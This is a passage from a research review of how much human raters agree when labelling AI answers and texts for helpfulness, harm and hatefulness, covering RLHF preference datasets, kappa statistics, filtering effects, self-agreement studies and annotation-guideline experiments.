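Many published figures describe only the ratings that researchers kept. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, analyzed the individual ratings in two public preference datasets, MultiPref and Nvidia's HelpSteer2, and included the pairs that Nvidia had removed for high disagreement. Four people compared each of MultiPref's roughly 10,000 pairs of answers. Two of the four had a graduate degree in a relevant field, according to *ResponseRank* (2025). Weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that penalizes larger disagreements more heavily, was only 0.268. In HelpSteer2, three to five people scored each answer's helpfulness on a five-point scale. Zhang and colleagues treated the difference between a rater's scores for the two answers in a pair as that rater's preference, and got a weighted kappa of 0.389.

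"Diverging Preferences" counts preferences as diverging when raters disagree about which answer is better and at least one has more than a slight preference. This happened on about 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Some of the gap may come from the number of raters per pair. If every rater has a 90% chance of choosing the more popular answer, three raters will split on 27% of pairs and four will split on 34%. Under a stricter definition, which counts only pairs where raters strongly preferred opposite answers, HelpSteer2 has the higher rate, at 15% compared with 11% for MultiPref.

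Nvidia's own figures for HelpSteer2 are much higher. In *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) report a weighted kappa of 0.465 for the first helpfulness scores and 0.791 for the released ones. The raters also compared the two answers directly, and in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) report 0.489 for those comparisons before filtering and 0.878 after. They first kept the three most similar ratings of each pair and dropped the 10% of pairs on which those three still spanned more than two points, which raised kappa to 0.843. They then dropped the 22% of pairs whose average rounded to no preference.

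Removing outliers would produce agreement even between raters who had none, although Wang and colleagues conclude that it is an effective way to improve agreement. Suppose five people toss a coin for each pair instead of reading the answers. At least three tosses must match, so keeping the three most similar always gives perfect agreement, a kappa of 1. The effect is weaker on a scale with six options, and trimming doesn't change a pair that had only three ratings. Even so, the trimmed figure of 0.878 isn't comparable with MultiPref's 0.268.

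*HelpSteer3-Preference* reports agreement of 0.890 after the same kind of filtering. It drops pairs with large disagreements because these suggest that the task was "overly subjective" or that raters missed something important. Raters' values may well differ on an overly subjective task, so the filter can remove contested content along with mistakes.

The released HelpSteer2 dataset leaves out about half of all the annotations collected. Nvidia's contractor removed ratings by people who consistently disagreed with others, which doesn't distinguish raters with unusual but steady standards from careless ones. The contractor and Nvidia also clarified edge cases as the work went on, such as how to score helpfulness when the user's request is unclear. This should have raised agreement if the instructions had been underspecified. The clarifications, removals and trimming together raised kappa for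 helpfulness from 0.465 to 0.706, but the published figures don't separate their effects.

Raters can also learn to agree. During work on *BeaverTails* (2023), a safety dataset, agreement at quality inspections rose from 60–70% to about 90% over two months. A batch needed 90% agreement to pass. The contractor's raters may have become better at recognizing harm, or only better at predicting what the inspectors would accept.

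*GuardTrace-VL* (2025) reports a Fleiss' kappa of 0.74 for three AI safety experts who labelled material harmful, potentially harmful or safe. Beforehand, they labelled 50 samples and discussed the ambiguous cases until they agreed on all of them. The paper describes the 0.74 as agreement on samples where the three experts' initial votes were all different. Kappa for those initial votes would be −0.5, so the 0.74 presumably measures agreement on labels the experts gave later.

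### The figures from 2022 and since

Anthropic left its crowdworkers to interpret "helpful" and "harmful" largely for themselves. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports that the crowdworkers agreed with the company's researchers on about 63% of roughly 320 comparisons. Random choice would give 50% agreement, so 63% corresponds to a kappa of about 0.26. Anthropic had already excluded pairs on which the crowdworker expressed only the weakest available preference, which should have made agreement easier.

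This figure doesn't measure how often the crowdworkers agreed with each other. Bai and colleagues also suspected that their sample was poor, because their preference model was several percentage points less accurate on it than on the full test set.

OpenAI's figure from the same year is higher. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the InstructGPT models, reports that the raters who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A second group of raters agreed 77.3% of the time without having taken OpenAI's screening test, in which applicants scored lower for disagreeing with the researchers, so the test probably doesn't explain the high agreement.

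Later percentages are similar. In *HREF* (2024), a test of how well models follow instructions, agreement among four raters ranged from 59.5% to 74.3% depending on the type of task. In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024), a group of trained experts and a group from the general public judged whether one answer was better than, the same as or worse than another, and the two groups agreed on 70% of 209 pairs. *Safe RLHF* (2023) reports 61.65% agreement when raters gave a single overall preference, and somewhat more when they judged helpfulness and safety separately.

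Some papers use Gwet's AC1 statistic, or AC2 for ordered scales, which assumes that raters guess only occasionally. It stays high when one label is rare. Two raters who each mark 10 of 100 answers harmful, with 4 in common, have a kappa of 0.33 but an AC1 of 0.85. The AC2 values in *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on its open chat models, and *Clarify User Expertise* (2026) therefore aren't comparable with kappas. Kappa can also be misleadingly low. During checks for *PairPref* (2026), one rater approved all 200 pairs of test situations and the other approved 199, so their kappa was 0 even though they agreed on 199 pairs.

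*RAGing Against Misogyny* (2026), which tests AI explanations of why a text is misogynistic, supplies the lowest recent figures apart from MultiPref's.

| Year | Source | Label | Raters per item | Statistic | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | *RAGing Against Misogyny* | Best explanation overall | 2 | Cohen's kappa | 0.29 (Italian), 0.33 (English) |
| 2026 | *RAGing Against Misogyny* | Faithfulness of an explanation | 2 | Cohen's kappa | 0.42–0.71 |
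| 2026 | *Clarify User Expertise* | Accuracy, comprehensibility, satisfaction | Several | Gwet's AC2 | 0.52–0.87 |
| 2026 | *SHARD* | More helpful answer | 3 | Kappa | 0.48 |
| 2026 | *Paved with True Intents* | Harmful prompt, two classes | 2 or more | Kappa | 0.55 |
| 2026 | *HarmThoughts* | Type of harmful behaviour | 4 | Fleiss' kappa | 0.74 and 0.80 |
| 2025 | *GuardTrace-VL* | Harmful, potentially harmful or safe | 3 | Fleiss' kappa | 0.74 after discussion |
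| 2025 | *HelpSteer3-Preference* | Preferred answer | 3–5, best 3 kept | Weighted kappa | 0.890 filtered |
| 2025 | Zhang and colleagues, on MultiPref | Preferred answer | 4 | Weighted kappa | 0.268 (39% of pairs diverging) |
| 2025 | Zhang and colleagues, on HelpSteer2 | Gap in helpfulness scores | 3–5 | Weighted kappa | 0.389 (24% of pairs diverging) |
| 2024 | Wang and colleagues, on HelpSteer2-Preference | Preferred answer | 3–5 | Weighted kappa | 0.489 raw, 0.878 filtered |
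| 2024 | Wang and colleagues, on HelpSteer2 | Helpfulness score | 3–5 | Weighted kappa | 0.465 at first, 0.791 filtered |
| 2024 | *HREF* | Preferred answer | 4 | Agreement | 59.5–74.3% |
| 2024 | *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* | Better, same or worse | 2 groups | Agreement | 70% |
| 2023 | *Safe RLHF* | Helpfulness / safety / overall | – | Agreement | 69.0% / 66.5% / 61.7% |
| 2023 | *Llama 2* | More helpful answer | 3 | Gwet's AC2 | 0.37–0.55 |
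| 2022 | Bai and colleagues | More helpful or more harmful answer | Crowdworker and researcher | Agreement | About 63% |
| 2022 | Ouyang and colleagues | Preferred answer | – | Agreement | 72.6% and 77.3% |

### Harmfulness compared with helpfulness

Taken at face value, the table suggests that people agree more about harm than about helpfulness. The harm labels from 2025 and 2026 have kappas between 0.55 and 0.80, while the unfiltered figures for helpfulness and overall preference lie between 0.27 and 0.49.

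But the raters who labelled harm mostly had more guidance. The eight raters for *HarmThoughts* had passed a test on telling similar categories apart. *GuardTrace-VL* defines "harmful" as giving detailed guidance or instructions for harmful actions, so a rater can often decide by checking whether there are instructions. The agreement figure of 0.55 from *Paved with True Intents* is more surprising, because the researchers chose borderline prompts that a strong safety classifier had got wrong.

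Kappa also depends on the share of harmful items. Researchers who study harm seek out harmful material, which tends to raise kappa. Agreement on harmful responses was also much lower in DisaBench.

*Safe RLHF* allows a fairer comparison because its crowdworkers judged both qualities in one project and the researchers used the same statistic for each. The crowdworkers agreed 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety. The rarity of harmful answers matters less here because the crowdworkers were comparing answers. If the order of the answers is random, each position should win about half the time, whether raters are judging helpfulness or safety. Taking chance agreement as 50%, the corrected figures are 0.38 for helpfulness and 0.33 for safety. The difference is small, and some of it may come from pairs in which neither answer was harmful and raters had little reason to call one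 safer.

MultiPref could be used for a larger test, because its raters recorded separately which answer was more helpful, more truthful and more harmless. Anyone with the individual ratings could calculate agreement on each.

OpenAI's experience suggests one reason harm can be the harder label. Ouyang and colleagues first asked raters whether an answer was "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because raters had to speculate too much about how people would use the answer. They instead asked narrower questions, such as whether the answer denigrated a protected class or contained violent content. The raters had lacked a fact about the user, which points to underspecification more than to a clash of values.

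### Overall and narrower labels

HelpSteer2's raters scored every answer on five scales, and Wang and colleagues published agreement for each. The raters seem to have agreed less on the narrower labels than on "helpful". If "helpful" is a thin verdict and the narrower labels have more descriptive content, raters should agree more on the narrower ones.

| Label | Weighted kappa at first | Weighted kappa after filtering | Standard deviation of scores |
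|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.465 | 0.791 | 1.27 |
| Correctness | 0.472 | 0.793 | 1.27 |
| Coherence | 0.169 | 0.428 | 0.65 |
| Complexity | 0.293 | 0.427 | 0.70 |
| Verbosity | 0.342 | 0.548 | 0.76 |

Raters agreed no more on correctness than on helpfulness, and much less on the other three. The last column explains most of this. Nearly all the answers were coherent, with an average of 3.64 out of 4, so the ratings varied little, and kappa is then low even if raters give similar scores.

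These figures can be used to estimate the typical gap between two raters. Weighted kappa is 1 minus the ratio of the average squared gap between raters to the squared gap expected by chance, which is about twice the variance of individual scores. The published standard deviations describe scores averaged over about three raters, which vary less than individual ones. After a correction for that, the typical gap is a little under one point on all five scales, so the raters were about as far apart on verbosity as on helpfulness. The filtering also favoured agreement on helpfulness, because the final step removed answers whose helpfulness scores differed widely, regardless of the scores on the other scales.

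In two other projects, raters did agree less on the overall label than on more specific ones. *Safe RLHF* reports 61.65% agreement when raters gave one overall preference, about five points lower than for safety and seven lower than for helpfulness. The researchers also inspected a tenth of the work, and approved less than 80% of the overall labels, compared with at least 90% of the separate ones. In *RAGing Against Misogyny*, two of the paper's authors judged whether explanations were faithful and which was best overall, considering correctness, clarity, usefulness and the absence of invented claims. Their kappa was lower for the overall choice than for any of the faithfulness judgments. However, there were only two raters, one an expert on online misogyny and the other a Master's student, and choosing the best of several explanations is a different task from judging one.

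These results are compatible if raters agree less on an overall label when it makes them trade one quality against another. Raters in *Safe RLHF* who gave a single preference had to decide how much helpfulness to give up for safety. HelpSteer2's raters seldom faced such a choice, because the more correct answer was nearly always the more helpful one too (helpfulness and correctness had a correlation of 0.94).

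This would be a difference in weighting, and as with Väyrynen's "painful", it doesn't require the overall label to be thin. The raters might also weigh safety and helpfulness differently only because nobody told them how to balance the two.

### Easy pairs, hard pairs and rival causes

A dataset's overall agreement figure averages pairs that almost anyone would judge alike with pairs that are nearly tied. *Llama 2* reports agreement towards the low end of its range when the two models won about equally often, as Meta's largest model and ChatGPT did, and higher agreement when one model was clearly better. A developer could therefore report higher agreement on the same label by comparing its model with a weaker one.

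Close calls also account for much of the disagreement in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*. The experts and the public gave different verdicts on 30% of pairs but preferred opposite answers on only 4.5%. On the other pairs where their verdicts differed, about 25% of all pairs, one group saw a difference in quality and the other didn't. The groups may have differed over how much better an answer must be to count as better, or both may have been unsure.

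The options raters are given also affect how much they appear to disagree. *SHARD* points out that all three raters gave different labels on only 1 of 50 pairs. Three people choosing at random among "A", "B" and "tie" would all differ 22% of the time, but if nobody ever chose "tie", at least two of the three would have to match, whatever they thought of the answers.

Even a raw figure from well-chosen pairs fits all three explanations of disagreement. Suppose raters choose between two answers, and two raters picked at random agree 70% of the time, which gives a kappa of 0.4. Noise would produce both figures if each rater had an 18% chance of choosing the wrong answer by mistake on every pair. Different values would produce them if all the raters agreed on 40% of the pairs and divided into two equal camps on the other 60%, because two random raters would then agree on half of the disputed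 pairs. Ambiguity would produce them if the user's request in each disputed pair had two readings and half the raters adopted each.

Zhang and colleagues had to read the disputed pairs to find out why raters disagreed, and they attribute most of the disagreement to factors such as style and unclear requests rather than to raters' errors.

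## Tests of whether raters agree with themselves

Asking the same raters about the same answers again later is the most direct way to find out how much of their disagreement is noise. A rater who misread an answer or clicked the wrong button probably won't repeat the mistake, but one who thinks that a plan for a five-day water fast harms the person who asked for it will probably still think so two weeks later.

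Having raters judge the same item twice helps to separate *momentary error*, which varies from one occasion to the next, from *stable personal difference*, which recurs each time. Momentary error lowers both self-agreement and inter-rater agreement, while stable difference lowers only inter-rater agreement. The gap between the two figures therefore helps to show how much of the disagreement is stable.

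### What the gap implies

Suppose that an item has two possible labels, that all careful raters would settle on the same one, and that each rater gives the wrong label at rate e, at random and independently. Two raters agree if both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = (1 − e)² + e² = 1 − 2e(1 − e)

In 2022, Anthropic's crowdworkers agreed with its researchers on about 63% of comparisons. If momentary error alone produced that figure, each person would have to be choosing the wrong answer on about 24.5% of pairs. A rater who judged the same pairs twice would then also agree with themselves about 63% of the time.

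Now assume, purely for illustration, that self-agreement was 85%. Then e is only about 0.08, and momentary error can bring agreement between raters down to 85% but no further. The rest of the disagreement must come from raters whose settled answers differ. Two such raters still give the same label when exactly one of them slips, which happens 15% of the time. If d is the share of rater pairs whose settled answers differ on an average item, then 0.85(1 − d) + 0.15d = 0.63, and d is about 0.31. More generally, if S is self-agreement and B is agreement between raters:

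d = (S − B) / (2S − 1)

The formula assumes that all raters are equally careful. Suppose half of them never err and the other half err 45% of the time, which is close to tossing a coin. Average self-agreement is then about 75%, because the careful raters always match themselves, but two raters picked at random agree only about 65% of the time. Applying the formula would give the false result that a fifth of pairs stably differ, when none do. Researchers therefore need to look at each rater's self-agreement as well as the average. Items that make everyone equally error-prone don't cause this problem, because they lower both figures by the same amount.

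### Hateful and offensive language

Researchers rarely collect a second set of ratings from the same raters. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found 56 that reported self-agreement. More than half of these were about machine translation. Most of the studies that gave enough detail had raters repeat items within a single session, when they might easily remember their first answers.

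Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (*Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*, 2023) asked native German speakers who were fluent in English to label 96 texts as hateful or not, then waited between two and eight weeks before having them label again. They analyzed the labels from the 22 people who passed every attention check. "Hateful" is a plausible thick concept, since calling a text hateful both condemns it and describes it as threatening or demeaning people for who they are. The researchers gave the raters a one-sentence definition and two examples, and deliberately left the rest to their judgment.

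The raters repeated their own label 74.5% of the time (a kappa of 0.49), while two different raters agreed 64.2% of the time. If the formula's assumptions hold, each rater erred on about 15% of items, and about 21% of rater pairs had a lasting disagreement about an average item. Momentary error alone would have made two raters disagree 25.5% of the time, but they disagreed 35.8% of the time, so it could account for most of the disagreement but not all of it.

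Some of the gap may come from uneven care. One rater repeated only 20.0% of their labels, which is oddly low, since random labeling would give about 50%. Perhaps this person was strict in one session and lenient in the other. Even the most consistent rater repeated only 91.6%, so the inconsistency didn't come only from raters who labeled at random.

For *Consistency is Key*, 16 American crowdworkers labelled 50 items in each of four tasks, then labelled them again two weeks later. Two of the tasks did not involve values. In these, raters judged whether one sentence follows from another ("entailment") and whether a word refers to something ("anaphora"). The researchers had chosen items on which earlier raters disagreed, which probably lowered both agreement between raters and raters' agreement with themselves.

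| Label | Options | Self-agreement | Agreement between raters | Gap (points) | Estimated pairs that stably differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful (Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran) | 2 | 74.5% | 64.2% | 10.3 | 21% |
| Offensive (*Consistency is Key*) | 2 | 74.4% | 68.3% | 6.1 | 12.5% |
| Sentiment (*Consistency is Key*) | 3 | 69.2% | 63.6% | 5.6 | – |
| Entailment (*Consistency is Key*) | 3 | 72.6% | 58.6% | 14.0 | – |
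| Anaphora (*Consistency is Key*) | 2 | 80.5% | 76.2% | 4.3 | 7% |

The formula doesn't apply to the tasks with three options, but the gaps are still informative. The largest is for entailment, although "follows from" isn't a thick concept. If a large gap were a sign of evaluative words, it should have appeared for "offensive". With so few raters and items, the ranking could easily change, but uneven care probably doesn't explain it, since every rater's self-agreement across the four tasks fell between 67.5% and 81.5%.

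Abercrombie and colleagues had hoped to use the two figures to infer why raters disagreed. High self-agreement with low agreement between raters would indicate a subjective item, and low figures for both would indicate an ambiguous or difficult one. Two researchers tested this by sorting items into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward, but their categories didn't predict the agreement figures. This was a weak test, because the two researchers had low agreement with each other (their kappas ranged from 0.02 to 0.47).

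Raters can agree with themselves more than about 75% of the time when they apply words like "hateful". Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran cite an earlier project in which experts who labelled abusive language under closer supervision reached a self-agreement kappa of 0.89. The crowdworkers' momentary errors may therefore come more from their training and working conditions than from the concept.

### Repeated ratings of AI answers

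Few published studies report how often raters agree with themselves when choosing between AI answers. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a rate from a small check. For questions they had previously asked ChatGPT, participants chose which of two answers they would prefer to receive. One of the two drew on personal information about them. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the pairs again, without seeing their earlier choices.

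When raters judged the 75 pairs again, they preferred the same answer in 51 of them (68.0%). They did so in 73.9% of the pairs where they had first called one answer much better, and in 58.6% of those where they had called it slightly better. Close calls were less stable, as one would expect if raters have settled standards but sometimes find two answers almost equally good.

A self-agreement rate of 68% corresponds to an error rate of about 0.20. If Anthropic's raters had been equally changeable, only about 14% of pairs would have to differ stably to bring agreement down to 63%. But 75 judgments are too few for a precise estimate. That share would be about 27% if the true self-agreement rate were 78%, and zero if it were 63%. Participants could also answer "about the same", and the 68% seems to count a switch to that option as a change, although it isn't a reversal. There is also no matching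 figure for agreement between raters, because all the participants judged answers to their own questions.

Repeated judgments of harm are even harder to find. Ghafouri and colleagues note that widely used preference datasets rarely show a rater the same answer twice. They found some repeats in PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for chatbot replies. One person scored the same polite reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions, a spread that is hard to explain by the person's views about greetings. However, they examined only the 44 repeats in which the two scores differed by at least 15 points, so their analysis doesn't show how often people are consistent.

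In PluriHarms, 100 people scored users' requests for harmfulness from 0 to 100. Nobody scored the same request twice, but three pairs of requests asked for roughly the same thing in different words. Raters gave the two versions scores within 15 points of each other 70.8% of the time, and more than 30 points apart 16.7% of the time. The share of raters whose scores were within 15 points was 89% for a question about the education of Goldman Sachs executives and 58% for a request to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems.

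Random error doesn't fully explain the reactor result. The average score was 79.6 for one wording and 64.7 for the other, and random errors would mostly cancel out over about 90 raters. Ghafouri and colleagues think the raters were responding to superficial wording, such as a mention of ignoring alarms. The raters may instead have thought the two requests differed in danger or intent, which would be closer to underspecification than to noise.

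A developer might drop inconsistent raters, but this can change what counts as harmful. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average. PluriHarms measured consistency by comparing how much a person's scores varied within a theme, such as self-harm, with how much they varied across a random selection of that person's scores. A filter based on this measure might therefore remove raters who carefully distinguish mild requests about self-harm from severe ones, along with raters who answer at random.

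### Asking raters to review their own labels

A changed label doesn't show whether the rater now regards the first one as a mistake. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VariErr NLI*, asked raters directly. Four people labelled 500 pairs of sentences by whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. They could give a pair more than one label and wrote a one-sentence reason for each label. At least a month later, they saw everyone's labels and reasons, without names, and judged whether each reason made sense for its label. The researchers counted a label as an error if nobody who had given it still thought their own reason made sense.

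Weber-Genzel and colleagues report that raters upheld 88.6% of their own reasons but identified errors of their own on 37.6% of the items. Agreement between raters rose from an alpha of 0.35 to 0.50 after the rejected labels were removed. Errors therefore caused some of the disagreement, but the items still had an average of 1.5 labels each. The researchers chose sentence pairs that had already received more than one label, so error rates on ordinary items may be different.

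The 88.6% isn't comparable with the self-agreement rates of about 75%, because accepting a reason you once wrote is easier than arriving at the same label from scratch, and a rater could accept reasons for several labels on the same item. The raters had also just read each other's reasons, so some may have dropped a label because the others persuaded them rather than because it had been a mistake. Xu and colleagues conclude that written reasons help put disagreement in context but don't fully separate error from legitimate variation.

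The method could still be useful for AI answers. A rater who marked the fasting plan harmful because she missed the advice to see a doctor would probably withdraw the label, while one who objects to helping anyone fast for five days would keep it. The raters' judgments of each other's reasons would also be informative. In *VariErr NLI*, 82.8% of the reasons were accepted by at least two of the other three raters, including many for labels they hadn't chosen. If raters did the same with reasons for calling an answer helpful, they would meet part of Gallie's fifth condition for an essentially contested concept, that each party has some appreciation of its rivals' criteria.

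### Memory, changes of mind and steady mistakes

Raters who remember their first answer may repeat it to be consistent, which would make their views look more settled than they are. *Consistency is Key* cites two studies in which self-agreement fell as the interval between ratings grew. But memory may not matter much after two weeks. In the hate-speech study, half of the repeated texts appeared in the other language the second time, which should have made the first answer harder to recall. Self-agreement was slightly higher for those texts (76.9%) than for texts repeated in the same language (72.3%).

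People can also change their minds for good reasons. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, describes an expert who divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labelled each segment's role in the story. The expert did this three times, five weeks to ten months apart. The boundaries were fairly stable (kappas of 0.47 to 0.73), but the labels were much less so (0.17 to 0.29). In two of the myths, the same role often began one step earlier or later than before. Random slips wouldn't produce such a regular pattern. The study had only one reader, but its results are a reason not to count every changed label as a mistake.

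Consistent carelessness has the opposite effect, because the formula counts a rater's repeated mistake as a stable difference. It also counts a stable difference when a rater always pictures a teenager asking about the fast. High self-agreement is therefore evidence against noise, but it can't distinguish contested content from underspecification or a repeated mistake.

One way to check for careless reading is to ask raters which words they relied on. In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) studied posts that some raters had labelled hateful and others merely offensive, and compared the words each rater had highlighted as grounds for the label. In 58% of the pairs of raters who chose different labels, both raters had highlighted more than half of the words that either had highlighted. These raters had evidently noticed much the same things, although they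 might still have wavered over the label. Muhumuza and colleagues concede that three labels per post aren't enough to distinguish different thresholds from noise.

A single round of ratings can also reveal stable differences if they are large enough. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, three experts scored AI answers about mental health, and their alpha for how well the answers handled boundaries and ethical disclaimers was −0.20. Random error alone would leave alpha close to zero. According to the paper, alpha was negative because when one expert scored an answer high, the others scored it low. But a related statistic, the intraclass correlation, was slightly positive at 0.087, which suggests that the experts ordered the answers somewhat alike. Perhaps at least one expert was consistently stricter than the others, which would be a threshold difference.

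## Experiments that change the instructions or let raters discuss

Changing the instructions tests whether a lasting disagreement comes from raters' values or from a gap in the instructions, which repeated ratings can't show. If raters disagree because the instructions leave a question open, they should agree more once they have an answer.

### Three sets of instructions for the same posts

In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021), Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues randomly assigned 60 crowdworkers in the UK to three groups of 20, each with ten men and ten women. All the groups labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

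One group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" A second group had detailed written guidelines and instructions to disregard their own feelings, and judged whether each post met the criteria for hate speech. A third group made the same judgment but had only a short definition of hate speech as abusive speech that targets a protected group, or its members for belonging to it.

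| Group | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Personal view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The guided raters had more to read than the personal-view raters, and they also answered a different question, about criteria instead of feelings. Either difference could have raised agreement. The short-definition group answered the question about criteria without the detailed guidance and agreed no more than the personal-view raters, so the change of question doesn't explain the rise. Röttger and colleagues also found no systematic difference between the short-definition and personal-view groups in which posts divided them, which suggests that people with only a short definition fall back on their own views.

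The control is imperfect because the short-definition group's prompt, as printed in the paper, doesn't ask raters to set their feelings aside. The guided group did get that request, which may have contributed to their high agreement.

Kappa depends on how common each label is, but the groups' kappas can still be compared. The published figures imply that the rarer label made up roughly a fifth of all labels in each group, so chance agreement was similar across groups (between 67% and 72%).

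The posts were unusually hard to label. Three people had labelled each one for an earlier dataset, and Röttger and colleagues used only posts on which those three had split two to one. Agreement on ordinary posts would probably have been higher in all three groups, so the guidelines would have had less room to improve it.

If random slips caused all the remaining disagreement in the guided group, each rater mislabelled only about 3% of posts. Slips at that rate would account for about 6 of the 26 points by which the personal-view group fell short of full agreement.

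But loose instructions may also make people less consistent with themselves. In Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran's study, people given a one-sentence definition of "hateful" repeated their own label only 74.5% of the time. If the personal-view raters were equally inconsistent, that alone could explain nearly all their disagreement with each other. Nobody in the experiment with those raters labelled a post twice, so it's unclear whether the guidelines overrode firm opinions or helped undecided people decide.

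### A shared meaning or a new rule

The rise in kappa from 0.20 to 0.78 looks like strong evidence of underspecification. On this reading, the raters already shared an idea of hatefulness and learned from the guidelines how to apply it to puzzling posts.

However, guidelines can also produce agreement by replacing a contested word with a rule that everyone can follow. Suppose motorists disagree about whether driving at 75 miles an hour is dangerous. If a researcher tells them to mark every speed above 70 as dangerous, their answers will agree almost perfectly, but they will still disagree about what is dangerous.

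Röttger and colleagues interpret their result in this second way, concluding that detailed guidelines can get raters to apply a specified belief instead of their own. In instructing the guided group, they also assumed that a post can meet the criteria without seeming hateful to the rater.

Anyone who writes such guidelines has to make choices that the word "hateful" doesn't settle. Khurana, Vermeulen and colleagues (2022), in *Hate Speech Criteria*, list five:

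- which groups can be targets
- whether a socially dominant group can be one
- whether it matters who is speaking
- what kind of negative reference to the group is needed
- what effects the speech might have

Several answers are defensible. For example, Belgian law, unlike Dutch law, treats language as a basis for a protected group. A definition might cover all attacks on a dominant group, only calls for violence, or none.

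Two teams could therefore write equally detailed guidelines that conflict. Raters within each project might agree with a kappa of 0.78 even if the two projects labelled many posts differently, and neither kappa would show what the raters meant by "hateful" before they read the guidelines. Khurana and colleagues think the choice of definition should depend on its purpose, since a social media platform may want a broader definition than a law-enforcement agency. They expect a clear definition to limit disagreement to borderline cases but not remove it, because even courts struggle to interpret hate speech consistently.

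Asking the guided raters for their personal view as well could distinguish the two readings. If the guidelines revealed a shared meaning, the personal answers should agree closely with each other and with the labels given under the guidelines. If the guidelines replaced the word with a rule, the personal answers should be about as divided as the first group's. Reading the guidelines may change raters' minds, so half of them should give their personal view first.

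A rougher test needs no new ratings, because Röttger and colleagues released their data. For each post, researchers could compare the majority label in the personal-view group with the majority label in the guided group. Frequent mismatches would suggest that the guidelines led raters to label posts differently from how most people would on their own. Matches would be harder to interpret, since the people who wrote the guidelines may have shared the majority's opinion.

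Researchers could also give different raters conflicting guidelines for what counts as "harmful" and ask whether each set misuses the word. If nearly everyone rejected guidelines that excluded attacks on a dominant group, that would be evidence that the word has a shared meaning that limits how guidelines can define it. If most people accepted either set as a reasonable policy, agreement between raters would look more like the result of following a rule.

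### Adding context and adding rules

Raters who lack a fact need a different remedy from raters who lack a rule. In *Judgment Sieve*, Chen and Zhang (2023) tried to identify which remedy each item needed. Their raters marked a range of acceptable scores instead of a single score. A wide range means the rater finds the item unclear, and ranges in different places mean the raters disagree.

They measure an item's ambiguity by the average width of its ranges. For disagreement, they take the share of one rater's range that overlaps another's and subtract the overlap to expect by chance, which is about equal to the width of the other range. They average this over the raters and reverse the sign, so that higher scores mean more disagreement. Here are three invented pairs of raters on a scale from 0 to 1:

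| | Rater A | Rater B | Ambiguity | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both unsure, same range | 0.2–0.8 | 0.2–0.8 | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| Both sure, far apart | 0.1–0.2 | 0.7–0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Both less sure, no overlap | 0.0–0.4 | 0.6–1.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The method separates the first two pairs well, but the third pair shows a weakness. These raters are less sure of their scores than the second pair, yet their disagreement score is four times as high. When two ranges don't overlap, the disagreement score is their average width, so it can't be high for raters who are certain and give narrow ranges. The items with the highest disagreement scores may therefore not include some disputes between the most certain raters, which are the most likely to involve contested content.

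Chen and Zhang had raters score 50 pairs of words for similarity and 50 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages for toxicity. One set of raters saw only the items. A second set also saw context, either a sentence using each word or the comment being replied to. A third set saw extra rules instead of context. Other crowdworkers had written these rules in small groups after discussing items they disagreed on.

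| Items | Change | Word similarity | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most ambiguous tenth | Ambiguity, after adding context | −21.4% | −25.7% |
| Most disputed tenth | Disagreement, after adding rules | −22.2% | −11.2% |
| All items | Disagreement, after adding context | +2.06% | +3.54% |

As intended, rules reduced disagreement on the most disputed items, and context reduced ambiguity on the most ambiguous ones. But each group contained only five items, a tenth of the 50, and each item had about five raters per condition. Items chosen for extreme scores also tend to look less extreme when fresh raters score them, even if nothing else has changed. There is some evidence that this doesn't fully explain the results, because context didn't significantly reduce disagreement on the most disputed items, and rules didn't significantly reduce ambiguity on the most ambiguous ones.

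The small rises in disagreement across all items weren't statistically significant by the researchers' standard. If they are real, they count against the idea that missing facts cause most disputes about toxicity. Chen and Zhang suggest that context made the comments clearer but brought out new disagreements about what toxicity is.

The rules helped half as much with toxicity as with word similarity, as you would expect if disputes about toxicity involve values. But with so few items, the difference could easily be due to chance.

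Giving raters the rules for all the items had no significant effect. Some of the rules were narrow, such as "Statements about policies not people are not considered toxic." Another was that demeaning or condescending statements are likely to be toxic, which explains one evaluative word with two more. Röttger and colleagues got a much larger effect from detailed guidelines, so the result for these short rules doesn't show that instructions can't increase agreement between raters.

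The people who wrote the rules were negotiating a standard, in Väyrynen's sense. Their instructions said that there was "no single correct answer" and that a rule only had to settle what to do when people disagreed. One group decided that antonyms such as "light" and "dark" count as similar. Raters can follow that rule without believing that light and dark are similar, just as they can follow a rule about toxicity that they think is wrong.

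### Disputes that discussion can settle

The raters who used these rules hadn't taken part in the discussions. In *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018) had crowdworkers discuss their own labels. The crowdworkers first worked alone, labelling either whether a text was sarcastic or whether it expressed a particular relation, such as one between a person and a place. The researchers then formed groups of three in which one person disagreed with the other two.

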